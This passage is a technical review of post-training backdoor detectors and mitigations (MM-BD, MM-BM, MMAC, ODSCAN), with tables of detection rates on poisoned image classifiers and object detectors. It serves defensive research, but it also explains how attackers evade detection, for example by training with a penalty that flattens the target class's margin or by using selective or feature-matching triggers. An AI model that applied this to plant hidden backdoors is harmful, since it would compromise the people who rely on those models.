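On CIFAR-10, the researchers used each pattern in two versions of the attack, one with a single source class and one with every class except the target as a source. They trained 30 models for each attack and 30 clean models, or 10 of each on TinyImageNet.

The MM-BD paper compares the method with six other post-training detectors. Neural Cleanse and TABOR search for patches, while PT-RED searches for a faint additive pattern. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the model towards one class. TND measures how easily small perturbations move inputs into each class. META trains many models with and without backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell them apart.

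The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that used every class except the target as a source class. A detection counted only if the detector flagged the model and identified the right target class.

| Detector | Chessboard | One pixel | Noise patch | Blended patch | Clean models passed | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 27 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 100% | 37% | 97% | 33% | 57% | 308 s |
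| TABOR | 93% | 93% | 73% | 87% | 70% | 58 s |
| ABS | 67% | 80% | 97% | 90% | 93% | 50 s |
| PT-RED | 97% | 100% | 13% | 63% | 77% | 343 s |
| META | 60% | 7% | 83% | 87% | 73% | 32 h |
| TND | 27% | 83% | 33% | 57% | 50% | 592 s |

The patch detectors generally did well on patches, and PT-RED did well on additive patterns. MM-BD was the only method that scored at least 90% on all four. When PT-RED and ABS were run together, with an alarm from either counting as a detection, they averaged 86% over the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, against 91% for MM-BD. But the pair cleared only 67% of the clean models.

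Neural Cleanse's perfect score on the chessboard is surprising, since faint image-wide triggers have defeated it in other tests. Perhaps a small piece of the pattern at full contrast was enough to activate these backdoors, so that a small mask existed. With one source class, the score fell to 67%.

MM-BD also did worse with one source class, averaging 85% over the five patterns instead of 98%, with a low of 77% for the single-colour patch. This fits the gap in the linear argument, where the poisoned examples guarantee a lead only over the classes they came from. But MM-BD does not use source classes, and its drop was modest compared with that of ABS on the noise patch, from 97% to 47%.

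On CIFAR-100, MM-BD detected every backdoor that used a one-pixel or noise-patch trigger and 90% of those that used a single-colour patch, and it flagged no clean models. On TinyImageNet it detected 9 of the 10 noise-patch backdoors, also with no false alarms. On GTSRB it detected between 87% and 100% of backdoors for three patterns and 73% for the chessboard. The chessboard was also its weakest pattern on CIFAR-100, where it detected 6 of 10 backdoors. That result is in the paper's appendix, not its main comparison.

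MM-BD's speed advantage over Neural Cleanse grew with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, MM-BD took 115 seconds per model, compared with 800 for Neural Cleanse. On TinyImageNet, it took about eight minutes, while Neural Cleanse took over three hours.

The comparison favoured the rival defences in one respect, because Wang and colleagues tuned those defences' detection thresholds for best performance but kept MM-BD's fixed at 0.05. However, they tested only one network architecture per dataset, such as ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They also poisoned enough images to ensure a high attack success rate, from 500 to 2,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

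### Lower scores in later tests

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the MM-BD paper, retested MM-BD with much less poison in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each backdoor still had an ASR of roughly 90%. For the noise patch on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or 50 images. At that rate, MM-BD's detection rate was 82% when all the other classes were sources and 66% when only one was.

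MM-BD's detection rates for the other single-source attacks were also lower than in the original tests, at 68% for one pixel, 52% for the blended patch and 32% for the chessboard. Fewer poisoned images cannot explain all of the drop, because the single-source blended attack used 1,000 (2%), as in the original study, where MM-BD detected 87% of the backdoors. Chance may account for part of that difference, since the 52% comes from only ten models, each scanned five times.

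MM-BD did much worse in a larger test by another group. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models with 12 architectures. It detected 39% of the backdoors and flagged 21% of the clean models, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 33% and 29%, which is hardly better than flagging models at random.

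Many of the attacks in that collection used warping or other complex triggers, but MM-BD also missed many backdoors triggered by ordinary patches. Yu and colleagues used eight different patches to plant backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, at a high poisoning rate of 10%. MM-BD detected 28 of 32 backdoors in EfficientNet, 8 of 32 in ResNet-18, the architecture used in the original CIFAR-10 tests, and only 2 of 32 in GoogLeNet. On traffic signs, it detected from 7 of 40 in GoogLeNet to 38 of 40 in PreActResNet-18. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences between the patches, which changed the margins by different amounts.

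*ArcGen* (2025) also found large differences between architectures. MM-BD's ROC-AUC against BadNets attacks ranged from about 0.95 down to about 0.45, which is slightly worse than chance.

The fact that both groups were promoting their own detectors hardly explains a fall from 100% to 25% on patches in ResNet-18. One difference is that Yu and colleagues trained their models with stochastic gradient descent, while Wang and colleagues used Adam, another standard training algorithm. This could matter because the size of the logits depends on how a model was trained, but neither group tested it. The original results evidently don't hold for every model of the same kind, and a user who doesn't know how a model was trained can't assume that MM-BD will work on it.

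### Removing the class's own features from the search

A clean class can have a large maximum margin because its own features are very distinctive. In a backdoored model, such a class can have a margin comparable to the target class's, which makes the target hard to detect. Yang and colleagues point out that the target class's margin comes from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while the other classes have only their ordinary features. The target class should therefore stand out more if the search could not use ordinary features.

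They show the idea with another linear model. Suppose that training builds each class's weights as a weighted sum of its training examples, so the target class's sum also contains a poisoned example b. Suppose also that the search covers only inputs at right angles to all the clean training examples of the class under examination. A clean class's logit is then always zero, but the target's can still be positive, because part of b lies outside the span of its clean examples.

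That last condition is a strong one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each class has 5,000 training images, which would probably span the entire space and leave no room for b. The practical method, called class subspace orthogonalization, therefore applies a softer penalty to the network's internal features. From ten clean images per class, the defender learns which features in the last convolutional layer identify the class. She then maximises

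margin of class t − λ · C_t

where C_t is the average similarity between the features of the image under search and those characteristic features of class t. The weight λ was 400 in the experiments.

The change helped most with single-source backdoors on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard | 0.2% | 32% | 78% |
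| One pixel | 3% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 2% | 52% | 84% |
| Clean models passed | none | 86% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty with the logit in place of the margin. This version matched the margin version on the one-pixel and chessboard triggers but detected only 88% of the noise patches and 78% of the blended triggers, which supports the original choice of the margin. The improved method now needs clean images from every class. Five per class worked nearly as well as ten, but with one per class the method correctly identified only 70% of clean models.

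### MM-BM: capping neuron activations

A user who detects a backdoor may have no other model to switch to. Wang and colleagues therefore added a mitigation method, MM-BM, which does not need a recovered trigger. MM-BM took second place in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition.

MM-BM relies on the boosting effect inside the network. If a trigger works by making some neurons abnormally active, a cap on each neuron's output should weaken the backdoor and leave clean images mostly unaffected. With h for a neuron's normal output and z for its cap, the new output is

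min(h, z)

Capping a neuron's output at 10 leaves an output of 4 unchanged and reduces an output of 60 to 10, without changing the weights.

The defender has to choose caps low enough to block the trigger and high enough for ordinary images. She starts with very high caps and lowers them by minimising

average squared change in the logits on clean images + λ · total size of the caps

The first term keeps the capped model close to the original on clean images, and the second pushes the caps down. The program raises λ while accuracy on the clean images stays at or above 95%, and lowers it when accuracy drops below that. In a convolutional network, all the neurons that apply the same filter share one cap. For CIFAR-10, the researchers capped only the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers.

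The MM-BD paper compares MM-BM with fine-pruning, NAD and the unlearning method from Neural Cleanse. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the model. NAD retrains a copy of the model on clean images, then uses that copy as a teacher for the backdoored one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remained on CIFAR-10 after each defence, with every class except the target used as a source.

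| Method | Clean images per class | Chessboard | One pixel | Noise patch | Blended patch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0 | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 91–92% |
| Neural Cleanse unlearning | 500 | 38.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 47.5% | 77–88% |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 52.4% | 71.6% | 89.5% | 75.5% | 91–92% |
| NAD | 250 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 81–88% |
| MM-BM | 20 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 88–91% |
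| MM-BM | 500 | 53.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 90% |

With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM reduced the attack success rate to about 12% or less for every pattern, including the single-source attacks, except the chessboard. NAD was the only method that worked on all the patterns, but it lost more clean accuracy and needed many more images. MM-BM was the fastest, at 25 seconds per model, compared with 34 to 43 for the others.

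Results varied more on the other datasets. The noise patch's ASR fell to 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on TinyImageNet. On GTSRB, the one-pixel trigger still worked 26.8% of the time and the chessboard 78.2%.

### Why the chessboard survived

MM-BD detected the chessboard backdoor in 90% of the CIFAR-10 models, but MM-BM with 20 images per class left the backdoor's attack success rate at 99.5%. MM-BD measures the trigger's combined effect on the output, while each of MM-BM's caps limits a single neuron or group of neurons.

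Because the chessboard changes each pixel by only about 1%, it cannot make any single neuron very active. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to respond with moderate changes in many neurons. Suppose a target logit is the sum of 100 neuron activations, each capped at 10. Without the cap, a noise patch might raise one activation from 2 to 60, adding 58 to the logit. The cap cuts this increase to 8. A chessboard might raise all 100 activations from 5 to 6, adding 100 to the logit, and the cap would not reduce this increase because every activation stays well below 10.

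The researchers checked this by choosing a second set of caps using triggered images instead of clean ones. These caps show how active each neuron has to be for the trigger to work. For the noise patch, some neurons needed far higher caps for triggered images than for clean ones. For the chessboard, the two sets of caps were almost the same, so any cap low enough to block the trigger would also have interfered with clean images.

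The detector probably also benefits from searching over all possible images. It can amplify a faint pattern well beyond the 1% the attacker used, reaching a margin that no triggered photograph would produce.

MM-BM penalises the size of the caps, although the theory behind it treats a large margin as the sign of a backdoor. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) corrected this mismatch with MMAC, which penalises the maximum margins directly. MMAC alternates between searching for images with large margins under the current caps and adjusting the caps to reduce those margins. This lets it lower many caps slightly if the margins depend on their combined effect.

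With 50 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, the chessboard's ASR was 82% after MM-BM and 26% after MMAC. The MMAC result had a standard deviation of 36 points across models. Clean accuracy was about 88% for both.

A further method, MMDF, detects triggered inputs at test time by comparing the outputs of the original and capped models. If the two models predict different classes, or their confidence differs abnormally, MMDF treats the input as triggered and corrects the prediction. This cut the ASR of the chessboard trigger to 0.45%, but MMDF classified only 67% of the chessboard images correctly, because blocking the attacker's class did not always restore the right one.

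The chessboard remained the hardest pattern to mitigate on other datasets. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) reports that the chessboard's ASR on CIFAR-100 was 27% after MMAC and 7% after MMDF. On GTSRB, it was 19% after MMAC and 18% after MMDF, while both methods reduced the ASR of the noise patch and the blended patch to below 1%.

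## When MM-BD misses a backdoor or raises a false alarm

MM-BD looks for the excess confidence a model develops when it overfits to a trigger. It can miss a backdoor the model learned without much overfitting, and it can flag a clean model that is unusually confident in one class.

### Weak backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested how a backdoor's strength affects detection, using a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. They trained ten models at each of four poisoning rates. These rates must be percentages of the target class, not of the whole training set, because a clean-label attack alters only images in that class, which makes up a tenth of the set.

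| Poisoning rate | ASR | Backdoors detected | ASR after MM-BM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 | 1.8% |

MM-BD missed four of the ten backdoors even at an ASR of 65%, where the trigger works on about two images in three. Missing a backdoor may not matter much at an ASR of 11%, because the attack has mostly failed. However, *Low-ASR Backdoors* argues that an attacker may deliberately accept a low ASR, since she can test inputs on her own copy of the model and needs only one that works. MM-BM, which caps neuron activations, worked equally well at all four rates but lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

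Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of trigger that a search for one fixed patch usually misses. With 10% of the images poisoned, MM-BD detected all ten warping backdoors (average ASR 96%) and eight of ten input-specific ones (ASR 99%). Wang and colleagues argue that input-specific triggers differ in their pixels but produce similar internal features in the network, so the model can still overfit to what they share. MM-BM lowered the ASR to 9% for warping triggers and 12% for input-specific ones.

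A backdoor can also remain detectable when all the margins in a model are small. Differentially private training limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise to the updates. Wang and colleagues trained five models this way with noise-patch backdoors. The margins of all the classes shrank considerably, but the target class's margin still stood out, and MM-BD detected all five backdoors. However, the models were only 58% accurate on clean data, so few people would want to use them.

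### Strong backdoors that MM-BD misses

A high ASR does not guarantee detection. Yang and colleagues, who retested MM-BD with as little poison as each attack needed, also tested it on several more complex triggers. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with every class except the target as a source. The colour-reduction trigger slightly coarsens the colours of the whole image, and the label-consistent attack is clean-label.

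| Attack | Lower poisoning rate | ASR at that rate | Detected at that rate | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 5% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| Input-specific | 5% | 92% | 76% | 88% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Colour reduction | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 66% |

The colour-reduction backdoor was the most reliable of the four at the lower poisoning rate, but MM-BD never found it there. Raising the rate made all four easier to detect, even when the ASR was already close to 100%. The amount of repetition in the training data therefore seems to affect detection separately from how often the trigger works, which fits the idea that repetition causes the overfitting.

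But the poisoning rate alone does not determine whether MM-BD detects a backdoor either. At the same rate of 1%, MM-BD detected the colour-reduction backdoor every time on GTSRB and 62% of the time on a 40-class part of TinyImageNet, although the ASR was lower on both than on CIFAR-10. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, make the related point that a backdoor can be obvious in a model's behaviour and still leave only a faint trace in its weights.

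MM-BD did much worse on backdoors with a single source class. It detected none of the warping or colour-reduction backdoors and 10% of the input-specific ones, although their attack success rates were 91%, 100% and 87% respectively.

Yang and colleagues also made single-source backdoors more selective. An ordinary single-source trigger often affects images from other classes too. Their noise patch sent 54% of such images to the target class in the ordinary version and 25% in the selective one. The ASR on the intended source class stayed above 90%, but MM-BD's detection rate fell:

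| Trigger | Ordinary single-source backdoor | Selective backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 66% | 40% |
| One pixel | 68% | 20% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 12% |
| Chessboard | 32% | 0% |

A selective trigger has to work together with features of the source class, so on its own it probably adds less to the target class's margin.

Some attackers train the model so that triggered images produce nearly the same internal features as clean ones. MM-BD detected none of the backdoors from one such attack, Bypass, and 4% of those from another, DRUPE, which plants the backdoor in a pretrained image encoder. It also detected only 16% of backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. If the network processes a triggered image much like an ordinary image of the target class, it may have no separate response to the trigger that could widen the margin. Yang and colleagues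 improved MM-BD by penalising the class's own features, which raised the detection rates to 40% for Bypass, 60% for DRUPE and 56% for Narcissus.

As in earlier tests, the results also varied with the network's architecture. Scans detected Yang and colleagues' noise-patch backdoor 42% of the time in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, and 68% of the time in the older VGG-16.

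### Two chessboards with opposite results

MM-BD detected the faint chessboard pattern in 90% of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, but it missed a very similar pattern in *Checkerboard*, even though the attack success rate was 95.7%. There, the target class's maximum margin was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96, and the p-value was 0.99.

Wang and colleagues' attack poisoned 2,000 images from other classes and relabelled them, while the attack in *Checkerboard* poisoned 20 images that already belonged to the target class and kept their labels.

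The linear model behind MM-BD suggests why the labels might matter. A relabelled stop sign forces the trigger to overcome the lead of "stop" and then create a lead for the target class, which is where the bound of 2τ comes from. If the altered image x_t already belongs to the target class, training only requires

(w_t − w_s) · (x_t + v) ≥ τ

The image can satisfy this without any help from the trigger v, so the bound no longer applies. When the attacker uses the trigger, its effect must still exceed the source class's lead, but need not exceed it by much. In the earlier example, where "stop" led by 4 and τ was 3, the trigger had to shift the difference by at least 7 for a relabelled image, whereas any shift above 4 is enough for a clean-label backdoor.

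Differences in pattern strength may widen this gap, because MM-BD searches over all images and can raise a faint pattern to full contrast. Neighbouring pixels differed by 3/255 in Wang and colleagues' pattern and by 20/255 in *Checkerboard*, which brightened one pixel by 10/255 and darkened the next by the same amount. Full contrast is therefore 85 times as strong as Wang and colleagues' pattern, but only about 13 times as strong as *Checkerboard*'s. In a linear model, a shift of 7 from the first pattern would grow to 595, and a shift of 4 from the second would grow to 51. Real networks do not scale up like this, but the calculation shows how a fainter trigger can be easier for MM-BD to find.

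Other results suggest that there is no single cause. Yang and colleagues cut the number of relabelled chessboard images to 250, with many source classes, and MM-BD still detected every backdoor. MM-BD also detected all of their backdoors from SIG, a clean-label attack with a faint wave pattern across the image, so correct labels alone are not enough to hide a backdoor. The small number of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation either, because *Checkerboard* used 520 on IN-100, or 40% of the target class, and the p-value was again 0.99.

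The training algorithm may also have contributed. *Checkerboard* used stochastic gradient descent, whereas both studies in which MM-BD caught the chessboard used Adam. Finding out which difference matters would require planting the same chessboard in models that differ in only one respect at a time. The training algorithm might also help explain Yu and colleagues' low scores for MM-BD.

### Attackers who know about MM-BD

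An adaptive attacker who controls training can keep the backdoor while reducing the target class's margin. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a backdoored model further with a penalty on that margin. With a strong enough penalty, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, but the attack success rate and clean accuracy both fell moderately.

A stronger version of the attack brought the margins of all the classes closer together. The resulting model had an ASR of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 88.8%, about three points below that of an ordinary backdoored model. Its p-value was 0.34, far above the 0.05 threshold below which MM-BD reports a backdoor.

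Wang and colleagues emphasise how much computing time the adaptive attacks need. Ordinary training took 35 minutes for 60 passes through the data. A single pass took 62 minutes with the basic adaptive attack and 642 minutes with the stronger version, because the stronger version has to search for the maximum margin of every class. But one pass of the basic version was enough to evade detection, and an hour or even eleven hours of computing would hardly deter someone who expected to profit from the backdoor.

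The need to control training is a more serious obstacle for an adaptive attacker. Someone who can only add altered images to a dataset lacks that control, but the supplier of a finished model has it, and MM-BD is meant for people who use models trained by others. The reviewers of the MM-BD paper listed the method's weakness against adaptive attackers as a concern, and the researchers accepted their assessment.

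MM-BM still removed the backdoor in the basic version, reducing the average ASR to 2.3% with a clean accuracy of 85.8%. Wang and colleagues did not report this test for the stronger version. Without an alarm from MM-BD, a user would also have to apply MM-BM to every model and accept some loss of accuracy, even on clean ones.

Yang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on their improved detector. In one, the target class was "dog" and the trigger was made of pieces of a dog's face, to resemble the features that the detector ignores. The detector caught 90% to 100% of these backdoors, depending on how strongly the attacker blended in the pieces. The other was an existing attack that makes poisoned and clean images harder to separate inside the network, and the detector caught 98% of its backdoors. Both attackers could only alter the training data, and neither flattened the margin directly,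 so these results do not show that the improved detector would work against the attack that defeated the original.

### False alarms on clean models

In theory, a threshold of 0.05 gives false alarms on 5% of clean models. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 11.3% and a true positive rate of 91.3%. With a threshold of 0.02, MM-BD missed more backdoors and the false alarm rate stayed at 11.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms but reduced the true positive rate to 82.3%.

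In a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, the usual threshold would produce about 9 correct alarms and 112 false ones. The stricter threshold looks much better, but the main CIFAR-10 test included only 30 clean models, and a detector with an actual false positive rate of nearly 10% could classify all 30 correctly by luck. A defender also has no clean models for her task, so she can't check whether a threshold of 0.005 suits it.

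Wang and colleagues blame the excess false alarms on the small number of classes, and their clean results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet support this. But having more classes evidently does not prevent false alarms, because Yang and colleagues found false positive rates of 24% on the 43 classes of GTSRB and 22% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, compared with 14% on CIFAR-10.

Unbalanced training data may explain some false alarms. A model trained on far more images of trucks than of any other class can become overconfident about trucks. Wang and colleagues tested this on part of CIFAR-10 by increasing the number of truck images while keeping 1,000 images of every other class. MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. The researchers suspect that imbalance also caused the false alarms on GTSRB, where MM-BD flagged 10% of the clean models.

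A backdoor can produce an abnormal margin without any class imbalance. This was tested because poisoning can enlarge the target class with relabelled images, so MM-BD might have been detecting only the larger class. When a backdoored model was trained on exactly 4,000 images per class, including the poisoned ones, MM-BD still gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

A model can also have one very confident class without a backdoor or unbalanced data. Wang and colleagues trained a clean model with an added reward for a large maximum margin in one class. It classified 91.4% of test images correctly, about as many as an ordinary clean model, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which would normally strongly suggest a backdoor. They note that an honest developer would have no reason to train a model this way. Still, a tiny p-value establishes only that one class is unusual, which can happen without an attack.

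In ordinary models, the cause of a false alarm is more likely to be a class with very distinctive features. The extreme case is an intrinsic backdoor, such as a photographer's watermark that appears in every training photograph of one class. The repetition MM-BD relies on would then be present even though nobody attacked the model. Wang and colleagues say that such a feature is hard to distinguish from a planted trigger, and that ruling out intrinsic backdoors in general remains unsolved.

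Yang and colleagues' penalty on a class's own features reduced the false positive rate from 24% to 14% on GTSRB and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. The defender needs clean images to apply it. If those images also carry the watermark, the method may correctly treat the watermark as one of the class's own features, but anyone who noticed the watermark could still use it as a trigger.

### When every class is a target

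MM-BD's outlier test, like Neural Cleanse's, is weak when many classes are targets. In an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for images from some other class, so the backdoors may raise all the margins together and no class stands out.

The margins still distinguish target classes from clean ones. Wang and colleagues planted all-to-all backdoors in ten CIFAR-10 models, with a separate noise patch for each pair of classes, and compared the margins with those from ten clean models. They measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 25%, so the highest possible value was 0.25. The measured area was 0.247, so fixed cut-offs in that range would have identified about 99% of the target classes on average.

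To set such a cut-off, however, the defender has to know how large a clean model's margins usually are for the task, and she normally has no clean model to measure. She can apply MM-BM without knowing which classes are targets, and it reduced the average attack success rate in these models to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%.

### Speech, point clouds and text

MM-BD transferred well to speech. Wang and colleagues tested it on networks that recognise short spoken commands from recordings of 8,000 values each. The trigger occupied 40 of these values and had an attack success rate of 99.4%. MM-BD detected all ten backdoored models and raised no false alarms on the ten clean ones.

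MM-BD did less well on point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points. The trigger was a small cluster of extra points that could pass for a real object, such as a ball carried by a pedestrian. Although the attack success rate was 99%, MM-BD detected only seven of ten backdoors and flagged two of ten clean models. Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors are responsible, because earlier work had found that a single added pattern can cause misclassifications even in clean point-cloud models. This could account for both kinds of error, since a naturally large margin can cause a false alarm in a clean model and make the target class look normal in a backdoored one.

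MM-BD is harder to apply to text because its search relies on small steps. Changing a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 still leaves a valid image, and the same is true of a value in a sound recording. Text consists of separate words or word pieces, called tokens, and a person can't type anything halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search could adjust those numbers in small steps to raise a margin. But most combinations of numbers don't correspond to any token, so the search could find a very large margin that no real text can produce, possibly in a clean class. Replacing each result with the nearest real token might lose most of that margin.

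Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. Wang and colleagues suggest genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best candidates found so far and do not need gradients. They did not test this on text.

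## ODSCAN: recovering patch triggers from object detectors

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD work on classifiers, which give each image one set of class scores. An object detector finds every object in an image, draws a box around each one and labels it. A backdoor in a self-driving car's detector can change an object's label, make the detector miss a pedestrian, or make it report a stop sign on an empty road. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adapted trigger inversion to object detectors. The method searches for a small patch that causes any of these errors, and it assumes that the patch works when it is close to the object it affects.

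### From thousands of candidate boxes to a few

An object detector first produces a large, fixed number of candidate boxes. SSD, a widely used design, produces 8,732 for a 300 × 300 pixel image. Each candidate has coordinates, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Most cover nothing of interest, and the model assigns these to an extra "background" class.

Two filters then reduce the candidates to the few boxes that a user sees. The confidence filter drops every box below a threshold, usually 0.05. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates: when two boxes have the same class and overlap heavily, it keeps only the more confident one. It measures the overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

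IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The filter normally treats boxes as duplicates when their IoU is at least 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which a detector produces four candidates for a photograph of a bear. One is labelled "kite" with confidence 0.01, and three are labelled "bear" with confidences 0.02, 0.73 and 0.92. The confidence filter removes the kite and the weakest bear. Non-maximum suppression then removes the bear at 0.73 because it overlaps with the one at 0.92. On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, about eight of SSD's 8,732 candidates survive per image on average.

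### Four effects of a backdoor

A trigger can affect an object detector in four main ways. Take an aerial photograph of a roundabout:

- Misclassification: the box stays around the roundabout, but its label changes to "airport".
- Disappearance, or evasion: the model no longer reports the roundabout.
- Appearance, or injection: the model draws a box around the trigger itself and labels it "roundabout".
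- Relocation, or localisation: the "roundabout" box moves away from the real roundabout.

Some triggers affect only the object that carries them. Reese and colleagues show a model that detects every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it. Other triggers can sit anywhere in the background and affect every object of the victim class, as the source class is usually called in object detection.

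Building a separate detector for each effect would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues look for a common description. Let D(x′) be the set of boxes and labels that the model reports for a triggered image x′. The backdoor has worked if

(b_v, y_v) is not in D(x′)

(F(b_v, b_t), y_t) is in D(x′)

Here b_v and y_v are the victim object's box and class, b_t is the trigger's box, and y_t is the target class. The function F gives the location of the false detection, which is b_v in a misclassification, b_t in an injection, and b_v plus a fixed shift in a relocation. In a relocation, the target class is the same as the victim class.

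Because "background" is also a class, each effect amounts to misclassifying one or more candidates. When a roundabout vanishes, a candidate has changed from "roundabout" to "background", and when a false one appears, a candidate has changed from "background" to "roundabout". Relocation combines the two changes. If a box moves right by its own width, it no longer overlaps its old position, so the candidate there changes to "background" and a different candidate, at the new position, changes to "roundabout". ODSCAN can therefore search for class changes without modelling how boxes move.

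### TrojAI's object-detection rounds

ODSCAN grew out of TrojAI, the detection contests that IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. IARPA wanted a way to check a finished model for hidden manipulation before the US intelligence community relied on it. In 2022, the agency extended the programme to more kinds of model and to mitigation. The organisers trained 19,264 models over the whole programme. Teams developed their detectors on a public training set and then submitted them to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran them without internet access on models the teams had never seen.

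Two rounds covered object detection. Round 10, which Majurski (2022) announced in *Round10 is Live on the Leaderboard*, used SSD models and larger Faster R-CNN models, all trained on COCO. The backdoors made the models misclassify objects or fail to detect them.

Round 13 followed in 2023 and was harder. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* explains that it added DETR, a transformer-based design, and included all four backdoor effects. The images were aerial photographs or street scenes with invented traffic signs. The organisers wanted to know whether detectors could handle different kinds of images, and whether a backdoor is harder to detect in a model with more spare capacity.

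They also trained models to ignore imitations of some triggers. The training images included patches that differed from the trigger in shape, colour, texture or position and had no effect. For example, a red square might activate the backdoor but a red triangle would not. Trigger inversion therefore has to recover these triggers quite precisely, since a rough likeness may not work.

### Why the ordinary search breaks down

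Neural Cleanse adjusts its patch in small steps, but the two filters in an object detector either keep a candidate box or discard it. Raising a box's confidence from 0.03 to 0.04 leaves the final output unchanged, so the optimiser gets no signal that the change helped. ODSCAN avoids this by working on the raw candidates, before either filter is applied.

Using all the raw candidates creates a different problem, which the same research group had described a year earlier in *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). They tried the obvious adaptation of Neural Cleanse, searching for a patch that changes every candidate near the victim object. In a classifier, the loss falls as the patch's ASR rises, but this relationship did not hold in object detectors. The loss was below 0.1 while the ASR was still zero for one disappearance backdoor, and it stayed above 10 while the ASR remained low for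 one misclassification backdoor.

To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the candidates in the same image with and without the attacker's real trigger. One victim object had 84 candidates around it, and the trigger changed only about ten of them. For the rest, it raised the confidence score for the target class by at most 10⁻¹⁰ on average.

Suppose the trigger raises ten candidates to a confidence of 0.9 and leaves the other 74 at 10⁻¹⁰. With cross-entropy, a candidate's loss is −ln p, where p is its confidence in the target class. The loss is about 0.1 for each of the ten and 23 for each of the others, so the average is about 20, and even the attacker's own trigger would look like a failure. With disappearance backdoors, the average loss can be low before the search has found a trigger. In the example that Shen and colleagues examined, 85% of the candidates near the object belonged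 to "background" even without one.

### The size of the search

The search also has far too many possibilities to try one by one. The defender does not know the target class, where to put the patch, or where the false detection should appear. In an image 300 pixels wide, there are 300 × 301 / 2 = 45,150 ways to choose a box's left and right edges, and as many ways to choose the top and bottom. That makes about 2 billion possible boxes. With 80 target classes, the number of combinations is

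80 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰

and each would need its own optimisation. Three observations make the search manageable.

A trigger usually works only near its object. In one TrojAI model, a patch changed the victim object's label when placed next to it but had no effect further away. Cheng and colleagues argue that a trigger that worked reliably from far away would need such heavy poisoning that simple tests could expose it. In the models where distant triggers worked, nearby ones worked too. ODSCAN therefore tries patches only on and around existing objects, which leaves a few positions instead of 2 billion.

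The model's candidate boxes cover almost every place where a false detection could appear. Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random boxes in an image and found the SSD candidate closest to each. Most pairs had an IoU above 0.5, which counts as a match. Searching only the candidates reduces the number of possible target boxes from 2 billion to 8,732.

Finally, a single search can replace thousands, because the defender does not have to choose among these 8,732 candidates in advance. When the optimiser pushes all of them towards the target class at once, the ones that the backdoor affects respond a little more than the rest. In a model with an appearance backdoor, some candidates already stood out after a few rounds, although none had enough confidence to pass the filter.

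These observations reduce the work to one search per pair of victim and target classes. COCO's 80 classes form 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs, not counting "background". That is still too many to search in a contest that allowed ten minutes per model. Neural Cleanse, adapted to object detectors, took 51 hours on average and 120 hours for SSD models trained on COCO.

### How ODSCAN finds a patch

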